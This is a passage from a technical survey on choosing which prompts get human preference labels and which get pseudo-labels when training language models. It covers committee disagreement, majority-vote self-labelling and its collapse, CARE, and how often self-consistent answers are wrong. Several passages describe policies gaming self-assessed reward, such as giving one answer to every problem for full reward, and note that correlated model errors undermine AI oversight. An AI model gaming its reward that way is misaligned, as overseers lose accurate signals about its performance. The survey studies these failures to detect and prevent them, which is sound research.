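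The choice of threshold mattered less than the choice of score. Otsu's method sent 46% of prompts to the labeller on average, with batches ranging from 19% to 66%. When Singhal and colleagues instead labelled the top 46% of every batch, the final win rates were almost the same. They also tried other fixed shares, with one seed each, and measured win rates against the starting policy using the same reward model that supplied the labels. Labelling the top 15% took 10,400 labels and reached a win rate of 66.2%. Otsu's threshold took about 27,000 labels and reached 63.8% to 64.6%, and labelling the top 65% took 39,800 and reached 66.8%.

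Otsu's method sets the cutoff at a gap in the scores without factoring in the cost of labels, so it can select far more prompts for labeling than training needs. The sweep doesn't show whether selecting prompts by disagreement still helps when only 15% are labeled, because the random control used only the larger share. A developer who wants to label so few prompts should rerun the control at 15%.

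In a separate run of 100 rounds, Singhal and colleagues had the labeller check all 6,381 pairs that the committee had labelled. The labeller agreed with only 76.4% of these pseudo-labels, even though they were for the committee's most confident pairs, on the prompts with the least disagreement. One reason may be that the committee was not always unanimous on these prompts. The median vote entropy in that run was 0.41, about the value when three of twenty members all vote for the same rival response, so many prompts with one or two dissenters would have fallen below the threshold.

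If those errors were scattered at random, the wrong labels would cancel an equal number of right ones, leaving a training signal about half as strong as one from error-free labels. If the errors shared a cause, such as a preference for long responses, the policy would learn that preference. The overall agreement rate can be the same in both cases, so a developer should also break it down by topic and by which response is longer.

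Singhal and colleagues also tried sending the pseudo-labelled pairs with the lowest confidence to the labeller. This raised the number of labels to about 38,000, and the policy did slightly worse.

AERO's extra computation was modest compared with the labels it saved. Across three Llama-3.2-1B runs, it generated ten times as many responses as online DPO and used about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67, but it needed 110,000 fewer labels, or nearly 1,200 fewer for each extra GPU-hour.

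### Asking only when the policy is unsure

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses a simpler rule that needs no committee, based on the gap in the DPO policy's implicit reward between two responses. If the gap is below a threshold, a person labels the pair; otherwise the policy's own preference becomes the pseudo-label. The paper's threshold of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% predicted chance that the higher-reward response wins. (The displayed formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the explanation and results follow the rule given here.) All gaps are zero before training, so people label every pair at first and fewer as the policy moves away from its starting point.

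Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related algorithm in a simplified setting. The reward must be a weighted sum of d known features, and the best response to any prompt must earn more reward than every worse one by at least a known margin Δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels then stays below a multiple of d²/Δ², so halving the margin quadruples the limit. The total reward lost by choosing worse responses stays below a multiple of d²/Δ. Both limits hold however many prompts arrive, so the algorithm eventually stops needing labels and almost stops making mistakes.

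The guarantee does not cover the method tested on language models. The algorithm in the proof measures how well earlier labels cover the features of a new pair, so it requests labels for unfamiliar pairs even when it predicts a large gap. It also never trains on pseudo-labels. The practical method does not request a label when the predicted gap is large, so it can skip an unfamiliar pair on which the policy is confidently wrong.

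Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 62,000 pairs that already had labels, revealing a label only when the rule required one. With 32,000 labels, the model averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with all 62,000 and 57.29 before training. The abstract of the 2026 conference version describes this as matching DPO's performance with about half the labels.

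The saving in labels is less impressive next to the other baseline. Ordinary DPO averaged 58.60 when stopped after 35,700 labels, so discarding over 40% of the labels without any selection lowered its average by only 0.06 points. The active method's lead also came entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, the active method averaged 61.7 and both versions of ordinary DPO averaged 62.0.

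In the same results, pseudo-labelling confident pairs gave a higher average than dropping them, which averaged at most 58.50 even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ji and colleagues therefore call pseudo-labels crucial, but the difference again comes from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, dropping the pairs did about as well or slightly better.

Pseudo-labels also changed how many human labels training used. With a threshold of 1.0, training used 40,000 human labels when Ji and colleagues dropped the confident pairs, but only 16,000 when they trained the policy on its own labels for those pairs. Training on those labels probably widened the reward gaps, so more pairs counted as confident. In the 16,000-label run, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell to 20.4%, from 27.9% before training, while the TruthfulQA score was the highest of any run. The average over all six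 benchmarks was still above its starting value, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the drop on GSM8K.

### When the majority answer becomes the label

Self-labelling is easier to evaluate on problems with checkable answers, because researchers can tell which pseudo-labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy answers a problem several times, and a program rewards the responses whose final answer matches a reference. If there is no reference, the program can instead reward responses that match the policy's most common answer.

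Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time. That answer is the majority of three samples 65% of the time, and training on the majority makes the policy give it more often. Once its probability reaches 80%, it is the majority 90% of the time. If the 60% answer is correct instead, the same process leads the policy to give it almost always, which explains why accuracy can rise at first.

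Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, followed this process in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight responses to each. With majority answers as labels, performance improved briefly and then fell sharply. The accuracy of these pseudo-labels had been declining before performance fell. Wang and colleagues also tried giving majority answers no weight in training when they differed from the true answers, and performance did not collapse. This masking requires the true answers, so it can't replace labels, but it shows that the wrong pseudo-labels caused the collapse.

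In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with every method they tested that bases its reward on the model's own agreement or confidence. All these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices. The researchers suggest using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

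Sharpening each problem separately does not explain why a policy would lose answers it had right, or why more training problems can make collapse worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) recounts that He and colleagues' runs were stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed consistently with 512 or more. Ding attributes this to the problems sharing parameters. Every problem reinforces a shared habit, such as favouring a particular number or format, whereas each problem's own answer receives only its share of the training. With more problems, individual answers take longer to settle, so a shared habit has longer to grow and override them. In the extreme, the policy gives the same answer to every problem and earns full reward.

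Ding tested this on a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction from its outputs prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In his simplified mathematical model, a policy that starts out confident enough about every problem never collapses, however many problems there are. He warns that this doesn't hold for real networks, which change internally as they train.

### Which wrong labels to correct

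Wang and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which problems get true labels when only some can have them: the obvious one of choosing those with the most scattered answers, choosing those whose responses had the lowest average probability, and choosing at random. In their first comparison, they helped all three rules by letting them choose only among problems whose majority answer was wrong, but training still collapsed.

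Their alternative score, the corrective advantage gap, measures how much the true label would change the training signal. The algorithm they use gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. The gap is the distance between the list of advantages under the true label and the list under the pseudo-label:

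gap = √ Σ (A_true − A_pseudo)².

Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. The pseudo-label rewards the five wrong responses, so each gets an advantage of 0.77 and each correct response gets −1.29. Using the true label would reverse the sign of every advantage, changing it by 1.55 for each wrong response and 2.58 for each correct one. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is therefore √32, or about 5.66, the largest possible with eight responses.

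| Eight responses | Vote entropy (nats) | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|---|
| Five right, three wrong in the same way | 0.66 | 0 |
| Five wrong in the same way, three right | 0.66 | 5.66 |
| Seven wrong in the same way, one right | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Two wrong in the same way, one right, five wrong in different ways | 1.91 | 4.41 |
| All eight wrong in the same way | 0 | 0 |

Vote entropy gives the first two rows the same score, although a true label would change nothing in one and reverse the training signal in the other. It also ranks the third row below the first, even though the third row's nearly unanimous wrong answer would suppress the only correct response.

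The last row shows a limit of the gap. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, they all get the same reward under either label, so every advantage is zero. The pseudo-label does no harm at that step, but the true label can't help either, because this algorithm can only make sampled responses more or less probable.

### CARE's two classifiers

Calculating the corrective advantage gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, trains two small neural networks to predict the gap. The networks' inputs are the language model's internal representation of the problem and of each response, the lengths of the responses, and how the answers are divided.

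The first network estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. The most reliable problems, 10% of each batch for the smallest Qwen model and 25% for the others, keep their pseudo-labels, with advantages scaled down according to the estimated reliability. For the rest, the second network predicts how many of the responses outside the majority are correct. This count and the size of the majority determine the gap, as in the table above. The problems with the largest expected gap get true labels, up to 20% of all problems. The remainder, about 55% of each batch for the two larger models, are dropped.

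The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the middle three columns, 20% of problems have true labels and the other 80% have pseudo-labels. "True gap" chooses the labelled problems by the actual corrective advantage gap, which a developer could not know in practice.

| Model | No true labels | Random | Vote entropy | True gap | CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
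| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Adding true labels for a random 20% of problems gave no consistent benefit, because training still followed the remaining pseudo-labels. Choosing those problems by vote entropy was no better. CARE recovered 55% to 88% of the difference between training with no true labels and training with all of them.

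Much of CARE's advantage probably comes from dropping some of its pseudo-labels. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on their labelled 20%, without pseudo-labels, every one of them improved, and CARE then beat most of them by a smaller margin. Dropping pseudo-labels also explains how CARE could do better than selection by the true gap, which kept all of its pseudo-labels. But the pseudo-labels CARE kept were useful, since removing them lowered its results.

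On logic puzzles about who is lying, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 12% before training, 9% after training on majority answers alone, 91% with CARE and 93% with all the true labels. Selecting prompts by vote entropy gave 30%, and selecting them at random gave 11%. The order reversed for the 4-billion-parameter model, which solved 13% with vote entropy and 30% with random selection, so disagreement was an unreliable guide even within one task.

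After the warm-up, CARE gets true labels only for problems that the first network classifies as unreliable. If that network wrongly classifies a kind of problem as reliable, no new label will correct the mistake, which matters in long runs. A few true labels for randomly chosen problems from the reliable group would reveal it. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and logic, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

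*Smart Picks in the Dark* also labels some problems, pseudo-labels others and drops the rest, but it drops the easiest ones. It estimates difficulty from a single response by counting the points in the reasoning that later steps keep referring back to, which tend to be where the model changes course. Problems with many such points get true labels, those in the middle get pseudo-labels, and those with few are dropped because the policy has little left to learn from them. With true labels for 29.3% of the problems and 57.9% used in training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 49.5% on mathematics, compared with 49.2% when trained on all the problems with true labels.

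Choosing problems by low self-consistency, with the same numbers labelled and dropped, gave 47.9%, and random choice gave 46.4%. On three more general benchmarks, self-consistency did slightly worse than random choice. These results favour response disagreement slightly more than those of Wang and colleagues, but in both experiments other selection methods made better use of the labels.

### From checkable answers to preferences

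Buying human preference labels for some prompts doesn't make the pseudo-labels on the rest safe. A policy can still learn mostly from its own mistakes if pseudo-labels supply most of the training signal. Dropping doubtful prompts is the cautious default, and a developer who wants to pseudo-label them should test whether that works better than dropping them. The idea behind the corrective advantage gap also applies here, because a preference label is most useful where it would reverse the policy's next update.

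Majority voting does not carry over well to general tasks because, as He and colleagues note, many of them have no suitable rule for deciding when two responses count as the same answer. A request for advice, for example, can produce eight different good responses and no majority. Preference pseudo-labels therefore usually come from reward models or from the policy's implicit reward, and the risk of collapse depends on which source is used. In AERO, training the policy on pseudo-labels cannot change the committee's judgements, though the policy can drift towards responses that the committee misjudges. In Ji and colleagues' method, the policy both produces the pseudo-labels and learns from them, which is much closer to majority voting.

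Unanimous error is also more dangerous with preferences than with mathematics problems. When all eight answers to a mathematics problem are wrong in the same way, the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. But when all the reward models prefer the worse of two different responses, DPO uses them as an ordinary training pair and moves the policy in the wrong direction.

In mathematics, a program can also guard against a wrong majority answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the majority answer only if the proof-checking language Lean verifies it. If the check fails or is inconclusive, the method penalises the majority answer and shares the reward among the other answers. It trained more stably than other methods without labels and reached about the same accuracy as training on true answers. No program can verify that one condolence letter is better than another,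 and on some pairs people are so evenly divided that neither pseudo-label is clearly wrong.

Researchers who train reward models on preference pseudo-labels rely on weaker protections. *GRAM-R²* (2025) filters out unreliable labels because errors can spread from one round of self-training to the next. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines a reward model's current preference with the average of its earlier pseudo-labels for the same input, so a single odd judgement has less effect. This averaging would not remove an error that the model repeats in every round.

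*PerSPL* (2026) uses only human-labelled pairs to calibrate the reward model's confidence, and restarts the reward model from random weights before each round. The restart removes any confidence built up in the last round, but the new pseudo-labels still reflect the old model's predictions.

*ABC-Align* (2026) pseudo-labels examples that already have human labels and uses the differences to estimate and correct the pseudo-labeller's bias. For example, if the pseudo-labeller picks the longer response 80% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time on the same pairs, the correction would remove the extra 20 percentage points. Selecting prompts by disagreement undermines this correction, because all the human labels then come from prompts whose sampled responses disagree. The bias may be quite different on the pseudo-labelled prompts, whose responses agree, so the correction needs some human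 labels on those as well.

### Signs that the loop is failing

A developer who trains on pseudo-labels should watch for the following:

- **Falling pseudo-label accuracy.** In Wang and colleagues' runs, this came before the drop in performance. Measuring it requires fresh human labels on prompts that the rule would skip.
- **Rising agreement without rising quality.** Ding describes self-assessed reward approaching its maximum while accuracy falls. The equivalent for preferences is a growing reward-model score while people's ratings stay flat or decline.
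- **The same response to different prompts.** A shared opening, format or refusal that spreads across unrelated topics suggests that a common habit is taking over. Comparing responses across prompts reveals this, whereas disagreement within each prompt only falls, which looks like progress.
- **A sudden fall in requests for labels.** Under a fixed threshold, this can mean that the policy has talked itself into confidence, as probably happened when requests fell from 40,000 to 16,000 in Ji and colleagues' experiment. A fixed share hides this completely and Otsu's method can too, so the developer should also record the raw scores. Average vote entropy in AERO stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 from early to late training, with no sign that the committee was losing its diversity.
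- **One skill declining behind a steady average.** The fall in GSM8K accuracy after training with a low threshold is an example. Separate scores for each kind of task would reveal it.

When one of these signs appears, the developer needs to know which pseudo-labels were in use and which version of the model produced them. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that never changes stored labels during a run. It applies accepted changes between rounds, writing a new dataset and a list of what changed. With such a record, a developer can return to the last good version of the policy, remove the pseudo-labels added since then, and send some of their prompts to people to label before continuing.

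## Whether agreement shows that a model knows the answer

Every rule for skipping prompts treats agreement, among samples or among reward models, as a sign that a human label would add little. There is a theoretical reason to doubt this when the samples come from a single policy, and several recent experiments measure how often the answer such samples agree on is wrong. Nearly all of these experiments use factual questions, because a program can check the answers.

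### What repeated sampling leaves fixed

When a developer samples ten responses to a prompt, the tokens vary by chance, but the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. The responses therefore show how one model spreads its probability over answers, but not whether another model that fits the training data equally well would answer differently.

Suppose three such models answer a question about the year a bridge opened. The first answers 1931 in 98% of its samples, the second answers 1932 equally often, and the third 1933. Each splits its remaining 2% evenly between the other two years. Ten samples from any one model are unanimous about 82% of the time, yet at least two of the models are nearly always wrong. Each model's own entropy is 0.11 nats, while the entropy of their average prediction is 1.10. The mutual-information score for committees is the difference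 between the two, 0.99, which is close to its maximum. Samples from one model can estimate only that model's own entropy, 0.11. With a committee of one, the average prediction is that member's own prediction, so the score is always zero, however often that member is wrong. *CoE* (2026) gives this limitation as its reason for adding a between-model term to semantic entropy.

The spread of a model's samples still gives some information about what it knows. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, so a model trained on little text about the bridge will often give scattered guesses, and more text would narrow them. That is probably why agreement and correctness go together. But the link depends on conditions that don't hold exactly. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Energy* that entropy would measure real uncertainty only if the training data matched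 the world and the model had fitted those data without bias. A model can settle on a wrong answer because its data repeat a popular misconception or because later training biased its responses.

### Opposite names for the same spread

Researchers disagree on what to call the spread of one model's samples. Ma and colleagues call it aleatoric uncertainty, as do Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) calls it epistemic, and measures it as the entropy of about five completions from one model. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from the prompt, such as when an instruction leaves out something important.

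A developer will pay to label a prompt if its high disagreement score is called epistemic uncertainty, but will drop the prompt if the same score is called aleatoric uncertainty. The score alone doesn't justify either decision, because it can be equally high for ten different good poems and for ten different guesses at a date.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that even the formal definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. In their example, a learner has ruled out every model except two, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many models remain. They also warn that calling uncertainty aleatoric (irreducible) discourages people from trying a better model or collecting more information.

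Using a committee does not fully solve the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which many methods, including deep ensembles, produced estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that were closely correlated with each other, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The epistemic estimates predicted noise in human annotations about as well as the aleatoric ones did. If reward models behave similarly, selecting pairs by mutual information will give labellers more pairs that people disagree on than the formula suggests.

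Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) give a more practical definition in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, counting uncertainty as epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it. Varying the weights tests what the model has learned, and adding a clarification to the prompt tests whether the prompt is ambiguous, but drawing more samples tests neither. For someone buying preference labels, the relevant experiment is to add labels, retrain and see whether the responses improve.

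### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a large test of self-consistency. Fifty-three students on a graduate computing course put overlapping sets of questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The others came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

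Self-consistency correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, gpt-4.1 had the highest average self-consistency, 0.89, and the lowest correlation. In 77% of its runs (one student's 50 samples on one question), at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. Its overall accuracy was 48%, slightly below the 52% of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions.

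A developer who skipped every run with at least 80% agreement would have missed about 71% of all the wrong majority answers. The majority was wrong in about 65% of the runs below that threshold, only 1.4 times the rate among the skipped runs. Agreement was a better guide for gpt-4.1-mini when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. It then reached 80% agreement in 59% of runs, and the majority was wrong in 28% of those, compared with about 62% of the rest.

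More samples would not have exposed most of these errors. For 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tried gpt-4.1 got at least 80% agreement even though no more than 30% of the samples were right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data by simulating samples as independent draws from each question's usual mix of answers. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In a separate test of five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, it reproduced nearly all of it.

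Agreement on a wrong answer therefore seems to come largely from sampling the same lopsided distribution repeatedly, as expected from the argument about fixed weights. Extra samples measure the model's preference for an answer more precisely but don't change it. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, that answer makes up more than half of ten samples 85% of the time, and more than half of fifty samples 99.8% of the time.

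Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected the position of the options more than knowledge of science. Ding took 48 questions and shuffled the order of the options twice. The accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and gpt-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. The sample is small and the error ranges overlap, but a model that favours a position can agree with itself for that reason alone. The same could happen when a model compares two responses, so a developer who uses a model as a labeller should show it each pair in both orders.

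The 48% figure is uncertain because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and a few GPQA questions seem to have wrong answer keys. Ding reran 48 questions on recorded versions and again found gpt-4.1 more self-consistent than gpt-4.1-mini (0.89 against 0.82), though both were 48% accurate. Newer models have since replaced both. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, three of Anthropic's Claude models were wrong on 20% to 43% of the GPQA questions where they reached 80% agreement. Opus 4.7, the most self-consistent of the three, was wrong on 36%, while the less self-consistent Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20%. The error rate therefore varies a great deal between models, and a developer cannot infer it from the level of agreement.

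### Errors that every sample repeats

The extreme case is prompt B in the earlier four-prompt example, where all ten samples give the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define such repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They first take the model's answer at temperature zero. If it is wrong, they draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and use an entailment model to compare meanings. The answer counts as a repeated error only if all sixteen responses mean the same thing. Drawing the 15 samples at temperature 1 would probably produce fewer repeated errors.

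In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on trivia and science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of errors repeated across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. For example, if a small model makes 300 errors and a large one makes 150, and each repeats 60 of them, the repeated share doubles from 20% to 40%. Selecting prompts by disagreement mainly finds the errors that a larger model would make less often anyway.

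Tan and colleagues then used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to test how well various scores separate wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and both sets of questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Score | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
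| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. A repeated error has about the lowest possible entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and right answers that vary a little score worse. The other rows are more informative because they show that a model's internal state contains some trace of the error that doesn't appear in its samples, and that a second model reading the same answer adds further information. However, Tan and colleagues needed answers already marked right or wrong to train the classifiers. The figures above come from classifiers trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to a developer's situation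 with new prompts.

Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong. Their baseline figures imply error rates of 14% to 44%, depending on the model and the questions. To tell right unanimous answers from wrong ones, they used the raw scores a model gives its tokens before it turns them into probabilities, on the theory that low raw scores are a sign of unfamiliar material. This gave an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on unanimous answers, where semantic entropy is always zero. The method takes almost no extra computation if the developer can read the raw scores, but it separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly.

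### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Ding did not test models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, which are now common. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one usually confuses the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, and drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks.

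His measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random from those for one question, give the same answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number giving wrong answer a. Suppose two of eight samples are right and six are wrong. If the wrong ones split three, two and one, the index is (6 + 2 + 0)/30 = 0.27. If they split five and one, it is 20/30 = 0.67. Six identical wrong answers give 1 and six different ones give 0. Accuracy is the same in all four cases, but the last is much easier to spot by disagreement.

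| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand times, although the comparisons are not fully independent. The index might have risen because reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves harder ones, on which wrong answers may naturally coincide. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. One comparison had too few problems left, and the index rose in the other nine.

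But reasoning also reduced the number of errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Multiplying each count by its average collision index gives about 44 and 13, so concentrated errors became rarer overall. A developer using a reasoning model will have fewer wrong answers to find, but disagreement will reveal a smaller share of them.

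Reasoning can also disrupt scores that use token probabilities. Althoubi fitted a weighted combination of six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability on the answer tokens counted in favour of correctness with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. He attributes this to the model having already committed to an answer during its reasoning, so that the probability reflects how firmly it has committed. He found no such reversal in the 32-billion-parameter model.

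### Post-training and stable false answers

Developers usually score prompts with a policy that has already been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and satisfy labellers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this stage makes false answers much more stable. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its average token probability was at least 0.95.

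The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each. The tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The tuned models were also confidently right more often, so the multiplier overstates how much less reliable confidence became. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 3% or 4% in the base models to between 11% and 26% in the tuned ones.

Huang and colleagues then took each question that the tuned models had confidently answered wrong and sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, the samples repeated the same false answer. Self-consistency and other checks could remove at most 5% to 8% of the confident errors without losing more than 3% of the right answers.

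Part of the increase came from the chat format used in tuning. But when Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as their base versions, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors, so changes in the weights account for much of the increase. They followed one Llama model through its training stages and found that training on example responses reduced its uncertainty about the first token. Preference optimisation then widened the gap between the chosen answer and the alternatives. DPO can therefore make agreement among a policy's later responses less informative. A version of DPO that limits this gap cut confident errors by up to 35% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

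Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models and 0.51 in the tuned ones. The second figure is unusually low, since Ma and colleagues got 0.70 on trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, another tuned model. Different sampling settings and different choices of which answers to score could explain the gap, so 0.51 should be treated as a warning rather than a typical value. A developer with access to the base model could test whether its samples give a better acquisition score for factual prompts, while labellers would still compare responses from the tuned policy.

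### Asking other models

If the weakness of repeated sampling is that it keeps the weights fixed, an obvious remedy is to ask models with different weights. Hamidieh and colleagues do this using only the text of the responses. They sample several responses from the model under test and from each of several others, and score the similarity of every pair of responses, with 1 meaning that two have the same meaning. Then

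- own spread = 1 − average similarity among the model's own responses
- total = 1 − average similarity between its responses and the other models' responses
- cross-model term = total − own spread.

The cross-model term, which they call epistemic uncertainty, is therefore the similarity among the model's own responses minus their similarity to the other models' responses. Some invented values illustrate this.

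| Case | Similarity to itself | Similarity to others | Own spread | Cross-model term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer that every model gives | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Repeated error that only this model makes | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Repeated error that every model makes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Equally good poems | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

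The cross-model term detects an error that only one model makes, which that model's own spread misses completely. It cannot distinguish an error that all the models make from a right answer. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend the total for predicting mistakes, but it ranks the poems first, so the cross-model term is safer for a pool that includes open-ended prompts. The cross-model term can still rise when nothing is wrong. For example, if the model under test always writes sonnets and the others write free verse, the term rises because the model's poems resemble one another more than they resemble the others'.

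The published formula includes each response's similarity to itself, which biases the average similarity upward. With only two poems from the model under test, the average becomes (1 + 1 + 0.35 + 0.35)/4 = 0.675 instead of 0.35, and the cross-model term rises from 0.05 to 0.375. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, on ten tasks. To keep the number of responses equal, they compared two samples from each of five models with ten samples from one. On average, the total predicted errors better than the model's own spread on every task. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, by 0.14 on conversational questions, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and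 from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of responses with the least spread, where improving a skipping rule matters most, the cross-model term was clearly higher for the wrong responses.

Those gains in ranking lead to smaller gains for a rule that has to accept or reject answers. When the 20% of HotpotQA answers with the highest uncertainty were rejected, accuracy on the rest was 66.2% if uncertainty was measured by the model's own spread and 69.2% if it was measured by the total, so even with the total, nearly a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

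The method worked best on tasks where correct answers are similar and wrong ones vary. It helped least on mathematics word problems, questions about scientific papers, and TruthfulQA. On one-sentence news summaries, the cross-model term alone worked poorly because many different summaries of an article are acceptable. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains elsewhere to the same cause. Models trained on similar text are also likely to repeat the same falsehoods, which may be another reason the method helped little on TruthfulQA.

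### Errors that models share

The third row of the table would matter little if different models rarely made the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a repeated error. This is somewhat encouraging, but the results of larger surveys are less so.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

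Choosing models from different developers helped only modestly. On the second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies a rate of about 54% for two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture, and about 40% for two that shared neither. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for developer and architecture. A developer who replaces a weak comparison model with a strong one will get fewer false alarms, but the strong model's remaining errors may be more similar to the policy's.

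Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

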